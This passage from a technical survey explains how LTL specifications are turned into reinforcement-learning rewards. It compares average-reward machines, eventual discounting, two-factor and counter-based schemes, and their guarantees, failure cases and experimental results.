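For F b, Alur and colleagues use a machine with two internal states that gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches b and 1 at every step afterwards. The average reward is 1 on every run that reaches b and 0 on every other run, so a policy's expected average reward equals its probability of satisfying the formula. For G ¬hazard, the machine gives 1 until the agent enters the hazard and 0 afterwards. Both translations preserve optimality in every environment. In the four-state example, a₂ now has an expected average reward of 1 for every q above 0, and a₁ has an expected average reward of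 p.

For GF b, a reward of 1 at each visit still favours frequent visits. Alur and colleagues prove that no fixed machine that reads only the labels can avoid this problem. The proof again starts by assuming that such a machine exists.

A finite machine must eventually repeat a cycle of internal states if every label contains b (a full cycle) or if no label does (an empty cycle). An agent might have to choose between repeating a full cycle forever and repeating an empty one forever, so every full cycle must have a higher average reward than every empty one. The machine has only finitely many cycles, so there is a smallest difference, ε, between the average reward of a full cycle and that of an empty one.

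The proof next picks an empty cycle from which the machine can take a detour that begins with b and returns to the same internal state. It builds a sequence of labels that takes the machine round the cycle m times, then through the detour, and repeats this forever. The sequence satisfies GF b. But if the cycle has k steps, the detour has k′ steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the detour raises the average reward by at most k′/(mk + k′), which is below ε/2 for large m.

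Finally, the agent chooses between this sequence and a gamble that has probability p of producing b at every step and otherwise never produces it. When p is close enough to 1, the gamble has the higher average reward, even though only the sequence is certain to satisfy the formula.

In this proof the whole environment, including the number of states, is chosen after the machine, so the time between visits can be longer than the designer allowed for. A machine designed for a particular set of states might still work, and Alur and colleagues left this as an open problem.

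### A machine built for the environment's states

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for every LTL formula. The paper first shows that the reward needs memory. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. The best policies make one visit and then stay at home forever, so their long-run average reward equals the reward for staying at home. A car that never visits the station has the same average, so no memoryless reward can separate the two policies, even if the designer knows all the probabilities.

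The construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. It uses the product of the environment with a deterministic Rabin automaton. With probability 1, a run that satisfies the formula settles in an accepting end component, where the agent can meet the automaton's acceptance condition.

If an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step in an accepting end component, it can earn the full reward while violating the formula. Suppose an agent can stay at home or travel to a charger and back, and the formula is GF charge. The home and the charger together form an accepting end component, so an agent that never leaves home would receive 1 at every step without ever charging.

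Le and colleagues avoid this by choosing smaller accepting components in which each state has exactly one permitted action. In the example, the agent must go to the charger when it is at home and return home when it is at the charger. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows the permitted actions, and 0 forever once it deviates. An agent that never deviates visits every state in the component infinitely often, including the charger.

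This removes the preference for frequent visits. The agent earns an average of 1 whether it reaches the charger every second step or every thousandth. In the earlier choice between a sure visit every second step and a gamble that succeeds with probability α, the sure option now earns 1 and the gamble earns α.

Le and colleagues prove the translation correct by comparing each policy's average reward with its probability of satisfying the formula. The average is never higher than this probability, because a run earns an average of 1 only by settling in one of the chosen components, and such a run satisfies the formula with probability 1. Conversely, any policy can be changed so that the agent follows the permitted actions once it reaches one of these components, and the new policy's average reward is at least the old policy's satisfaction probability. The highest average reward therefore equals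 the highest satisfaction probability, and every policy that achieves the highest average also achieves the highest satisfaction probability. Similarly, a policy within 0.01 of the best average is within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability.

In the main theorem, the machine records every transition the agent has taken and works out the components from that record, so the designer doesn't need to know which transitions are possible. A new transition may reveal a way out of a supposed component or a previously undetected component, so the machine disregards earlier deviations whenever the record grows. This can happen only finitely often because there are finitely many transitions. An agent that stays in a supposed component will, with probability 1, eventually discover any way out.

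The record makes the machine very large. With five environment states, two actions and two automaton states, the product has up to 100 transitions, and so up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different records. If the designer already knows the possible transitions, the machine needs only the states of the automaton and one extra state for deviations.

### Reaching the average through discounted problems

If a reward machine stops giving rewards after a deviation, the agent may be unable to return to the product states it has left, but most average-reward learning methods assume that it can. Le and colleagues instead solve a sequence of discounted problems on the product of the environment and the reward machine. In round k, they use a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, require an accuracy of 1/k and allow a failure probability of 1/k². Standard algorithms for discounted rewards can meet these requirements.

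The permitted failure probabilities add up to about 1.64 over all rounds, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. The best average reward exceeds the next best by a fixed gap, as was the case earlier for the satisfaction probability. Once the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the accuracy is fine enough, every successful round returns a policy with the best average reward. From some round onwards, every returned policy is therefore optimal for the formula.

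This is compatible with the impossibility theorem. Each of these discount factors fails in some environment, but in any given environment only finitely many rounds go wrong. The learner cannot tell when the last bad round is over.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, object that this schedule of discount factors is unrelated to the structure of the environment, and that Le and colleagues did not implement their method. Both criticisms are fair. But Palasamudram and colleagues understate the earlier result when they describe it as convergence in value only, because the theorem shows that the policies themselves become optimal.

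Their method for formulas like F b uses no rewards. In stage k, the learner assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ, estimates the environment from samples and computes a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the goal. The assumption eventually becomes true, though the learner doesn't know at which stage. On nine standard benchmarks, the policy's success probability settled at stage 2 in the median case. The method extends in principle to all of LTL, because the task reduces to reaching the states from which the agent can satisfy the formula with certainty.

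### Learning from one unbroken run

Kazemi and colleagues restrict the formula and the environment to get a practical algorithm. They require an absolute liveness formula and a communicating environment, which rules out gambles that could fail irreversibly. Under these conditions, the highest satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1, because an agent that can satisfy the formula at all can always reach a state from which to do so. A reward of 1 for each accepting transition is therefore almost enough.

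The agent learns from a single run and never restarts, which causes trouble when the automaton makes an irreversible choice. For the formula FG a ∨ FG ¬a, the automaton has to commit to one of the two alternatives. After that, the agent can still move freely in the environment, but it can never explore the other half of the product.

The construction therefore adds a reset action, which returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the environment as it is. This is harmless if the agent resets only finitely often, because a finite beginning does not affect whether the formula is satisfied. To stop the agent from resetting forever, each reset carries a penalty.

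The penalty has to be large enough to stop policies that keep resetting from being optimal. Suppose that every memoryless policy that keeps resetting does so on at least 1 per cent of steps in the long run. A penalty above 100 then makes the average reward of all these policies negative, so none of them can be optimal. But this percentage depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the method does not solve the general translation problem. In the experiments, a penalty of 1 was enough in most environments, but one used 150.

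The guarantee also covers only memoryless policies on the product. For the formula FG a, an agent could repeatedly stay at a, leave and reset, staying one step longer each time. The resets become so rare that the average reward is the same as for staying at a forever, yet the agent violates the formula. This does no harm in practice if the learning algorithm produces only memoryless policies. Under the machine of Le and colleagues, this resetting policy would not be optimal, because the rewards stop for good once the agent deviates and has no new transitions to discover.

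To find the policy, Kazemi and colleagues use Differential Q-learning. It keeps an estimate r̄ of the average reward and a value Q for each action in each state. After each step it computes

δ = reward − r̄ + (highest Q in the new state) − (Q of the action taken),

and then adds small multiples of δ to r̄ and to the Q of that action. Subtracting r̄ keeps the values finite without a discount. The convergence proof assumes that the agent can get from any product state to any other, that the values have a unique solution up to an added constant, and that the learner keeps updating every action in every state with comparable frequency.

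Kazemi and colleagues compared this method with two older schemes based on discounted Q-learning, one by Hahn and colleagues and one by Bozkurt and colleagues. In the first comparison, no method could return to the start. Each method ran with 200 random combinations of learning settings on each example, for 10 million steps per combination. On many examples, no combination worked for the older schemes. On every example, at least one combination for the new method produced a policy that satisfied the formula with probability 1, although other combinations failed.

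In the second comparison, the older schemes could use episodes, and Kazemi and colleagues tuned every method by hand. The new method was fastest on three of the ten examples and slowest on three. The slowest cases included the two largest products, with 5,183 and 15,426 states, where it took 2.5 to 5 times as long as the fastest scheme. Its main advantage is therefore that it works without resetting the environment, rather than faster learning.

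They also consider an agent that should maximise a second reward among the policies that satisfy the formula. Suppose the formula is GF charge and the agent earns 1 for every step it stays away from the charger. If it stays away for k steps between visits and spends two steps on each visit, its average reward is k/(k + 2). A larger k is always better, so no fixed k is optimal. The agent can average 1 and still satisfy the formula only if its visits keep getting rarer forever, which takes unlimited memory. Their algorithm finds finite-memory policies with an average as close to 1 as desired.

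### What average reward repairs and what it costs

Average reward removes the incentive to rush and the discounting of distant harm in every environment, and with a suitable reward machine it also removes the preference for frequent visits. But it gives the agent no reason to be quick. In the four-state example, a₂ has an average reward of 1 whether the agent waits ten steps or ten million, and a learner may see no reward during the wait.

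The structure of the environment also matters more with average reward than with a discount. Many average-reward methods require a weakly communicating environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. A dead end or inescapable hazard usually breaks this condition, and so does a reward machine that permanently stops giving rewards.

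Researchers have begun to develop methods for the general case. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) uses algorithms that adjust the policy directly. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) presents a method that splits the environment into parts where the agent can move freely, learns the best average reward for each part, and then learns which part the agent should settle in.

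Even in weakly communicating environments, learning can be slow. *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) analyses a standard average-reward algorithm and measures an environment's difficulty by the expected travel time between its states, together with the time needed to leave the temporary ones. By this measure, an environment is harder if the charger is a thousand steps away, even though the distance doesn't change which policy is best.

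Average reward is also not robust to small estimation errors. In the safety example, an agent that estimates q as 0 when it is 0.00001 will choose to wait and will eventually enter the hazard. An error of that size would barely change a discounted objective, because discounting gives little weight to what happens after the first few thousand steps.

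## Discounting only when an accepting state is visited

Average reward removes haste by ignoring delay. Several other schemes keep a discount but apply it at each accepting visit instead of at each step. Since the time between visits doesn't affect whether a run satisfies the formula, the reward can shrink after each visit and stay constant between visits. This removes haste and the preference for frequent visits, but a run can still collect a lot of reward from accepting visits before it fails.

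### Turning endless visits into a single arrival

Hahn and colleagues reduce the problem to reaching a target, a new state they add to the product MDP. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it moves to the target with probability 1 − ζ, which ends the run in success. With probability ζ it carries on as before. The agent maximises its probability of reaching the target, however long that takes.

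A run with K accepting visits misses the target only if it continues after each one, which has probability ζᴷ, so it reaches the target with probability 1 − ζᴷ. This probability is 0 with no accepting visits and 1 with infinitely many. At ζ = 0.99, it is 0.01 for one visit, about one half for 69, and 0.993 for 500.

One drawback is that the reward comes late. At ζ = 0.99, the agent needs 100 accepting visits on average to reach the target, so training episodes have to be long. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) instead gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, whether or not it ends the run. Each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, so the probability of reaching the target equals the expected number of rewards multiplied by 1 − ζ.

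The agent can also stay in the ordinary product MDP, where the run doesn't end at random. It then receives ζⁱ for an accepting transition that comes after i earlier accepting transitions, because ζⁱ is the probability that a run with random endings would have lasted that long. Hahn and colleagues sum up the rule as "discount whenever you have earned a reward".

Three years later, Voloshin and colleagues proposed the same total under the name eventual discounting, with accepting states in place of accepting transitions. The agent receives 1 at each accepting state, multiplied by γ for every accepting state it has already visited. Steps outside accepting states carry no discount. A run with K accepting visits therefore collects

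1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴷ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ).

Multiplying by 1 − γ doesn't change which policy is best, and it gives 1 − γᴷ, the probability of success in the construction with the target when ζ = γ. We can call 1 − γᴷ the score of the run, and its expected value the score of the policy.

### Which failures disappear

For F goal, a policy's score under eventual discounting equals its satisfaction probability for every γ. The automaton is in no accepting state until the agent reaches the goal, and it then stays in one forever, so K is either 0 or infinite. At the earlier fork, the long route scores 1 and the short route scores 0.4.

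This doesn't contradict the theorem of Alur and colleagues that no discounted reward is right for F b in every environment. Their proof relies on the rewards after some step t adding almost nothing to the total, but if waiting isn't discounted, a reward a million steps away can still count in full.

A policy that visits a charger every second step and one that visits every thousandth step both score 1, so risking failure for more frequent visits no longer raises the score. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then every optimal policy does too, whatever the value of γ. Such a policy scores 1, and a policy that sometimes fails scores less, because a run with only a finite number K of accepting visits scores 1 − γᴷ, which is below 1. For example, the eager policy for the rod makes one accepting visit on the half of its runs that fail, so it scores 1 − γ/2, while the patient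 policy scores 1.

But for G ¬hazard, every step before the hazard is an accepting visit, so eventual discounting is the same as ordinary discounting. At γ = 0.99, the best policy for the reward still takes the corridor that ends in the hazard instead of the crossing with a 1 per cent risk.

### How much satisfaction probability can be lost

For any formula, Voloshin and colleagues bound how far the satisfaction probability of a score-maximizing policy can fall below the best achievable. P(π) is the satisfaction probability of a policy π, S(π) is its score, and O(π) is the expected number of accepting visits on runs that violate the formula. The proof compares P and S in two steps.

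1. Every satisfying run scores 1, and no run scores below 0. So S(π) is at least P(π).
2. A failing run with K visits scores 1 − γᴷ. This is at most K log(1/γ), where log is the natural logarithm, because e⁻ˣ is never below 1 − x. So S(π) is at most P(π) + O(π) log(1/γ).

Now let π* be the best policy for the formula and π′ the best policy for the reward. Then

P(π*) ≤ S(π*) ≤ S(π′) ≤ P(π′) + O(π′) log(1/γ).

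The middle inequality holds because π′ has the highest score. The loss in satisfaction probability is therefore at most O(π′) log(1/γ). The published theorem gives a weaker bound, 2 log(1/γ) times the largest value of O over all policies. The factor of 2 appears because its proof allows for an error in either direction for both policies, although the score can only overestimate the satisfaction probability.

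If O has a largest finite value, the loss goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. Hahn and colleagues had already used a similar argument to show that the loss can disappear completely. As with haste, this happens in a finite product MDP once the possible overestimate is smaller than the gap in satisfaction probability between the best and second-best deterministic memoryless policies.

The largest value of O is finite if the product MDP is finite and we consider only deterministic memoryless policies. Under any such policy, a failing run eventually gets stuck in a part of the product with no accepting states. The probability that it visits accepting states more than n times before then shrinks geometrically with n, so the expected number of visits is finite. There are finitely many such policies, so the maximum over them is also finite. At least one of them is optimal for the reward, so the restriction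 does not lower the best achievable reward.

Without the restriction, O can be unbounded across policies, even in a tiny environment. Suppose an agent can stay at a charger or walk into a pit. A policy with memory can charge n times and then walk into the pit, for any n. A randomised memoryless policy can walk into the pit with probability ε after each visit to the charger, which gives 1/ε visits on average. O is finite for each of these policies, but it grows without limit as n increases or ε approaches zero.

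Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can become vacuous for infinite sets of policies, but claim that finite precision solves this in practice because a computer can represent only finitely many policies. That isn't quite enough if the environment has infinitely many states. A single policy could then fail after exactly n accepting visits with probability proportional to 1/n², which makes the expected number of visits infinite. Even when the largest expected number is finite, it may be far too large for the bound to guarantee anything at a realistic γ.

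### A loop that leaks

The remaining loophole exists only in environments where no policy is certain to satisfy the formula. Suppose the formula is GF charge and the agent can use one of two chargers. After each visit to the near charger, the agent falls into an inescapable pit with probability 0.001. The far charger is safe to use, but the agent reaches it with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls into the pit.

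An agent that keeps using the near charger will eventually fall in, so this policy satisfies GF charge with probability 0. The other policy satisfies it with probability 0.9.

Let V be the expected total for the near charger. The agent receives 1 for the current visit and makes another one with probability 0.999, so V = 1 + 0.999γV. Multiplying the solution by 1 − γ gives a score of

(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.999γ).

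At γ = 0.99, this is about 0.91, more than the 0.9 for the far charger. The best policy for the reward therefore uses the near charger and violates the formula with probability 1. The length of the trips between visits makes no difference.

The corridor was harmful only because the agent could not leave it. Here the agent can choose again after every safe visit, but this doesn't help because it faces the same choice each time. If visiting the near charger was worth the risk before, it still is.

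The far charger has the higher score only when γ exceeds 1/(1 + 9ε), where ε is the probability of falling in after each visit. For ε = 0.001, this threshold is about 0.9911. The threshold rises as ε gets smaller.

| Probability of falling in per visit | Average visits before the fall | Score of the near charger at γ = 0.99 | γ above which the far charger wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.503 | 0.9174 |
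| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.910 | 0.9911 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.9991 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.99991 |

For any fixed γ below 1, a small enough leak makes the wrong policy optimal, so checking that γ is large enough requires knowing the leak. The required γ also rises if the alternative is less reliable. With ε = 0.001 and a far charger that the agent reaches only half the time, γ has to exceed 0.999.

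The leaking policy makes 1,000 accepting visits on average before it fails. At γ = 0.99, the theorem therefore bounds the loss at about 20, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1. The bound rules out the leaking policy only when γ is above 0.99955.

A robot that charges once a day and lasts 1,000 days on average fails GF charge completely. Voloshin and colleagues see some consolation in the fact that a wrong policy of this kind is hard to tell apart from a successful one. The robot may indeed be more useful than one with a one-in-ten chance of getting stuck on the first day, but that is a reason to write a different formula.

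### A small discount between visits

When time is undiscounted, several sets of values can satisfy the Bellman equation, and Q-learning may settle on the wrong one. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues avoid this in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* by using two discount factors. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. Any other state gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by γ, which is much closer to 1. Because every step is now discounted, the values are unique.

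Bozkurt and colleagues prove that each policy's value tends to its satisfaction probability if both factors approach 1 and

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0.

The condition means that γ has to approach 1 faster than γ_B. The reason is clearest in a loop of k steps with one accepting state. Starting from that state, the value of staying in the loop forever is

(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γᵏ⁻¹).

The value should be 1, because the agent satisfies the formula. With the settings used in the experiments, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the value is 0.999 if the agent visits an accepting state every second step, 0.911 if it visits one every 100 steps, and 0.504 if it visits one every 1,000 steps.

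The preference for frequent visits therefore returns when the gaps are long. With these settings, a gamble with a 0.95 chance of leading to accepting visits at every step has a higher value than a policy that is certain to visit an accepting state every 100 steps. Raising γ fixes this error, but the error in the leaking loop depends on γ_B. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that every finite environment has a threshold above which the optimal policy also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. A learner can't compute the threshold from their proof, because the threshold depends on the smallest difference between two policies' satisfaction probabilities.

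They tested the scheme in two grid worlds where the robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways. In the first, the robot has to settle forever in a cell labelled a or b and never enter an unsafe cell, labelled c. The shortest route has a 20 per cent risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned to take a longer route without this risk. For two cells from which it could succeed with probability 0.8, the learned values were 0.79 and 0.81.

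In the second, more complicated task, the robot had to move between its charger and a baby, and alert an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton had 47 states and the product had 940. For this task, they describe the routes the robot learned but give no satisfaction probability.

### Counting the visits

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, let the reward depend on how many accepting visits the agent has already made. They add a counter to the product MDP and increase it by one at each accepting visit, up to a fixed maximum. A visit with reward r multiplies later rewards by 1 − r, and every other step multiplies them by γ. No reward may exceed a limit U. If every visit earns exactly U, the scheme is the same as that of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = 1 − U.

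In the experiments, the reward is 0 at the first accepting visit and rises in equal steps until it reaches U when the counter is full. Early visits are weak evidence of success, so the reward for them is small. Suppose a run makes ten accepting visits and then fails, U is 0.1 and the counter stops at ten. Ignoring the small discount on other steps, this run scores 0.65 with a constant reward of U and 0.37 with the rising reward. Runs that satisfy the formula still score 1. The learned values don't depend on the counter, so the agent doesn't have to relearn each situation for every count.

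Shao and Kwiatkowska also try to say how to choose U and γ, where earlier work had mostly proved that suitable values exist. Shao repeats this criticism of earlier schemes in a later thesis, and warns that a poor choice can lead to the wrong policy. Let C be the expected number of accepting visits before the agent gets stuck in a part of the product with no accepting states. Let D be the expected number of non-accepting states before it settles in a part that satisfies the formula, and N the expected number of steps between visits there. The proposed settings are

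U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(CN + D).

A designer who doesn't know these numbers can use upper bounds. If the environment has n states and every possible transition has probability at least p, then C and D are at most n/p, and N is at most n.

The rule is useful as a guide to scale, but it doesn't guarantee the right policy. With a leak of 0.001, C is 1,000 and the rule gives U = 0.001. If every visit earns this amount, the near charger scores

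0.001/(1 − 0.999²) ≈ 0.50.

It would therefore still beat a far charger that the agent reaches with probability 0.4. Preventing this requires a smaller U than the rule requires, and how much smaller depends on the satisfaction probability of the best alternative.

### What the experiments measured

The best test of a learned policy is to compute the probability that it satisfies the formula. Shao and Kwiatkowska did this with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the probability from a complete description of the environment and the policy. The learner has no access to this description. Shao and Kwiatkowska ran every method 100 times in three environments, comparing their own methods with those of Hahn and colleagues, Bozkurt and colleagues, and Hasanbeig and colleagues.

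Their full method also uses "counterfactual imagining." After each real step, the algorithm computes what would have happened if the automaton had been in each of its other states, and learns from those cases too. This takes no extra steps in the environment because the algorithm has a complete description of the automaton.

In the first environment, the grid with the random gate, some accepting states are easy to find but lead to a dead end. The full method learned fastest. The methods of Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. learned more slowly, and the method of Hasanbeig et al., which uses an ordinary discount, did not converge.

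The second environment was a frozen lake of 8 × 8 tiles, where the agent moved in the intended direction only a third of the time. It had to keep returning to one of two camps without ever falling into a hole. The full method reached the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps, while the three older methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million.

Most of this gain came from counterfactual imagining, since a version without the counter was about as fast on the lake. The counter helped more in the third environment, an office with icy patches and a choice between two patrol tasks. There, the method reached the optimal policy in 96.8 seconds with only the counter, 70.2 with only counterfactual imagining, and 27.5 with both.

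The experiments used U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 in all three environments. The general bounds are much stricter. For a lake with 64 tiles and transition probabilities of at least one third, they give a U of about 0.005 and a γ of about 0.99992. The learned policies were still optimal, so the bounds can be far stricter than a particular environment requires.

Shao and Kwiatkowska also varied the settings in the grid with the gate. With U = 0.5 or γ = 0.9, the learner did not converge to the optimal policy. The result for U = 0.5 fits the calculation above, because ten accepting visits followed by failure would score 0.93 at that setting, even with the rising reward. More cautious settings, U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995, did no harm.

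Hahn and colleagues had also used a model checker, on 21 models, and their method found the highest possible satisfaction probability on all of them. But on 19 this probability was 1, so in theory any ζ gives the right policy. One of the other two only required the agent to reach a goal, which is also safe for any ζ. So at most one of the 21 models could have contained a leaking loop that beats a better policy.

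Learning can fail even when the optimal policy satisfies the formula for every value of ζ. Hahn and colleagues showed this with the two-chain model described earlier, in which only the second chain satisfies the formula. The second chain always scores higher, but if the first contains 20 accepting transitions and ζ is 0.5, the first scores 0.999999. After 20,000 episodes at low values of ζ, Q-learning could not distinguish the two chains, so its policy chose between them at random and satisfied the formula half the time. At higher values of ζ, it learned to choose the second chain.

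The experiments of Voloshin and colleagues provide less evidence about satisfaction probability. The team trained agents in a Minecraft-style grid, a small Pacman game, a flat continuous world and a driving simulator, and judged from the final policies' behaviour that the agents accomplished every task. They correctly note that nobody has a good way to compute satisfaction probabilities in continuous environments, but the grid and the Pacman game have finitely many states, so they could have used a model checker there.

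Their main method and baseline also both use eventual discounting. The main method adds a form of counterfactual learning similar to Shao and Kwiatkowska's. This addition clearly sped up learning everywhere except in the driving simulator. The results therefore support the counterfactual method, but they don't show whether eventual discounting produces better policies than an ordinary discount.

### Deep-learning systems

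Recent deep-learning work cites eventual discounting but trains without it. In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) train a single neural network to follow many formulas, including ones not seen in training. They extend the bound of Voloshin and colleagues to this setting by averaging over the formulas, but they train with an ordinary discount because eventual discounting gives the same score to an agent that reaches a goal in ten steps and one that takes ten million. They accept that the best policy for their reward may have a slightly lower probability of satisfying the formula.

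During training, the network receives a sequence of things to reach and things to avoid. It gets a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid, and either event ends the episode. On 16 complex tasks that an agent can complete in finite time, the trained networks had success rates between 86 and 100 per cent. They were usually faster and more reliable than two earlier systems.

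For tasks that never end, such as returning to both a blue and a green region forever, Jackermeier and Abate report the average number of accepting visits per episode. On one such task in a simulated robot world, their system averaged 4.16 visits and the earlier system averaged 3.14. This average reflects how quickly the agent completes the loop, but doesn't show whether it could continue forever. A policy with a 0.001 chance of failing permanently at each visit would look almost perfect over four visits. Jackermeier and Abate describe how to add eventual discounting to their system but leave testing it to future work.

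*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) also uses an ordinary discount, on the grounds that it gives a better training signal in practice. It describes this finding as consistent with Jackermeier and Abate's, although they had not tested eventual discounting. The system also gives a penalty of 1 when the automaton reaches a dead end, so that the agent can learn from failed episodes.

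Such a penalty hardly affects the leaking loop. Suppose every step at a charger is an accepting visit, so that ordinary and eventual discounting are the same. At γ = 0.99, the near charger has an expected total of about 91.0 and the far charger 90. The penalty lowers both totals by about 0.1, to about 90.9 and 89.9. The far charger is the better policy, but it loses about as much as the near one because its risk of the pit comes at the start, when the penalty is almost undiscounted.

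The choice of discount factor remains a compromise between correct rankings and stable training. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) recommends starting with a low factor and raising it until training becomes unstable. If the agent should complete its task, or one round of a repeated task, within H steps, the paper suggests keeping the factor's Hth power above about 0.05. For H = 1,000, this means a factor of at least 0.997.

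The same paper warns that with too low a discount factor, a policy that visits an accepting state at each of the first 1,000 steps and then never again can beat one that visits every 1,000 steps forever. If the same discount applies to every step, the second policy has the higher total only when the factor exceeds about 0.999999, so 0.997 is far too low. Eventual discounting ranks the two policies correctly for every γ, but at γ = 0.99 their scores differ by only 0.00004, which a neural network is unlikely to detect.

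## Keeping the goal reachable and never reaching it

Under eventual discounting, the time between visits to accepting states does not reduce the agent's return. Reaching the goal later is therefore worth as much as reaching it now, so the agent can put it off at every step and never reach it. This indefinite deferral can happen even when every value the agent has learned is exact.

### Waiting costs nothing at any single step

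In the earlier two-state example from So and colleagues, the agent must eventually reach state 1. In state 0 it can wait or go to state 1, and both actions have value 1. The table compares policies that wait n steps and then go. The discounted score is γᵀ, where T is the step at which the agent arrives.

| Policy | Undiscounted score | Discounted score at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| go at once | 1 | 0.990 |
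| wait 10 steps, then go | 1 | 0.895 |
| wait 100 steps, then go | 1 | 0.362 |
| wait 1,000 steps, then go | 1 | 0.00004 |
| wait forever | 0 | 0 |

Without a discount, every policy that eventually goes to the goal is optimal, with a score of 1. A policy that waits n steps and then goes matches "wait forever" for those n steps, so as n grows, these policies converge to waiting forever, which scores 0. You can't see this drop by comparing actions one step at a time, because waiting and going both have value 1 at every step. Waiting has that value only if the agent goes later, and an agent that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting never goes.

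Safety formulas have no such drop. A run that enters the hazard does so at some particular step, so a run is safe if every finite prefix of it also begins some safe run. For G q, where q depends only on the current state, So and colleagues prove that an agent need only take a best-valued action at every step.

A discount below 1 breaks the tie. At γ = 0.99, going at once is worth 0.99 and waiting one step first is worth 0.98. But the same difference means the agent would now accept up to a 1 per cent risk of a dead end to arrive one step sooner. Raising γ reduces both effects. At γ = 0.99999, the agent accepts hardly any extra risk, but going beats waiting by only 0.00001, and a learner whose estimation errors exceed that gap may still wait.

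Average-reward values can avoid this trade-off. Kazemi and colleagues use Differential Q-learning, which subtracts the average reward at each step. Waiting a step therefore lowers an action's value, even though it does not change the long-run average.

### Discounting when only success or failure matters

Discounting need not cause haste if the task involves no probabilities. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (Li, Gong and Herbert, 2025) studies continuous systems, such as vehicles, that must reach a target safely whatever disturbance they meet. Its value function is negative exactly at the starting points from which a controller can guarantee success. The discount factor is e^(−γt), so a larger γ here means heavier discounting. Discounting changes the size of the value but not its sign, so every positive γ identifies the same starting points.

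They nevertheless warn that a controller following the slope of this value function may not reach the target in finite time, because the system can "travel freely" first. This warning seems too strong when the values are exact. Their equation implies that outside the target, the best control makes a negative value V fall at a rate of at least γ|V|. Since V has a lower limit, it can't keep falling this way, so the system must enter the target, at least where V is smooth. Without a discount, the required rate is 0, and a system that drifts forever at a constant V would satisfy the equation.

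The problem becomes a practical one when a computer has to approximate V. In one example from Li and colleagues, a point with a maximum speed of 1 has to come within a distance of 1 from the origin without ever being 2 or more away. From near the edge, this takes one second, or 50 time steps. At γ = 100, the values become so flat that the solver stops after 6 steps, before it has finished. The controller they recommend takes the fastest safe route, but it needs the intermediate values for every step of the trip. With γ at 0.5 or 1, the solver ran for 78 or 85 steps, which was enough.

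*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also proves that a discounted value function of this kind is the only solution of its equation. It leaves random environments to future work. In those environments, discounting can favor a policy that reaches the goal sooner over one that is more likely to reach it.

### Postponing the jump

With an LDBA, the agent can also postpone the jump. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) counts the agent's "guess" as wrong if the agent can't visit the accepting states after the jump, so an agent can avoid a wrong guess by never jumping.

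In the rod example with the formula FG upright, eventual discounting applies no discount between visits, so several actions tie for the best possible score of 1. Before the jump, the agent can push a hanging rod or leave it alone and still keep that score within reach. Once the rod is upright, the agent can jump, hold or even knock the rod down again without lowering the score. An agent that always takes a best-valued action may therefore leave the rod hanging forever and never jump. It avoids only the eager policy's mistake of jumping while the rod hangs, which it could make under ordinary discounting.

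The agent could also raise the rod and hold it up forever without jumping. This run satisfies FG upright, but the automaton never accepts it and the learner records a score of 0.

Formulas such as GF charge need no jump, but the agent can defer each visit separately. It may charge a hundred times and then put off the next visit forever. For formulas that require several such visits, So and colleagues fix an order. If the agent must keep returning to both a woodpile and a saw, their policy heads for the wood, then for the saw, and then starts again, without deferring any trip. A policy that only compares values could stay in one place, because the woodpile and the saw both remain reachable from there.

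### Penalties that never fall due

Another option is to penalise the agent for violating F goal, but the agent never receives this penalty because no finite prefix violates the formula. A designer who knows the environment can instead penalise the agent for entering a dead end. The failure set defined by So and colleagues contains every history that no continuation can turn into a success. An agent that waits in state 0 never enters this set.

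A penalty of this kind can break the tie in favor of never reaching the goal. Suppose going leads to the goal with probability 0.99 and to a dead end with probability 0.01, while waiting is safe. If the only reward is a penalty of 1 for the dead end, going has an expected reward of -0.01 and waiting has a reward of 0, so waiting forever is the only optimal policy.

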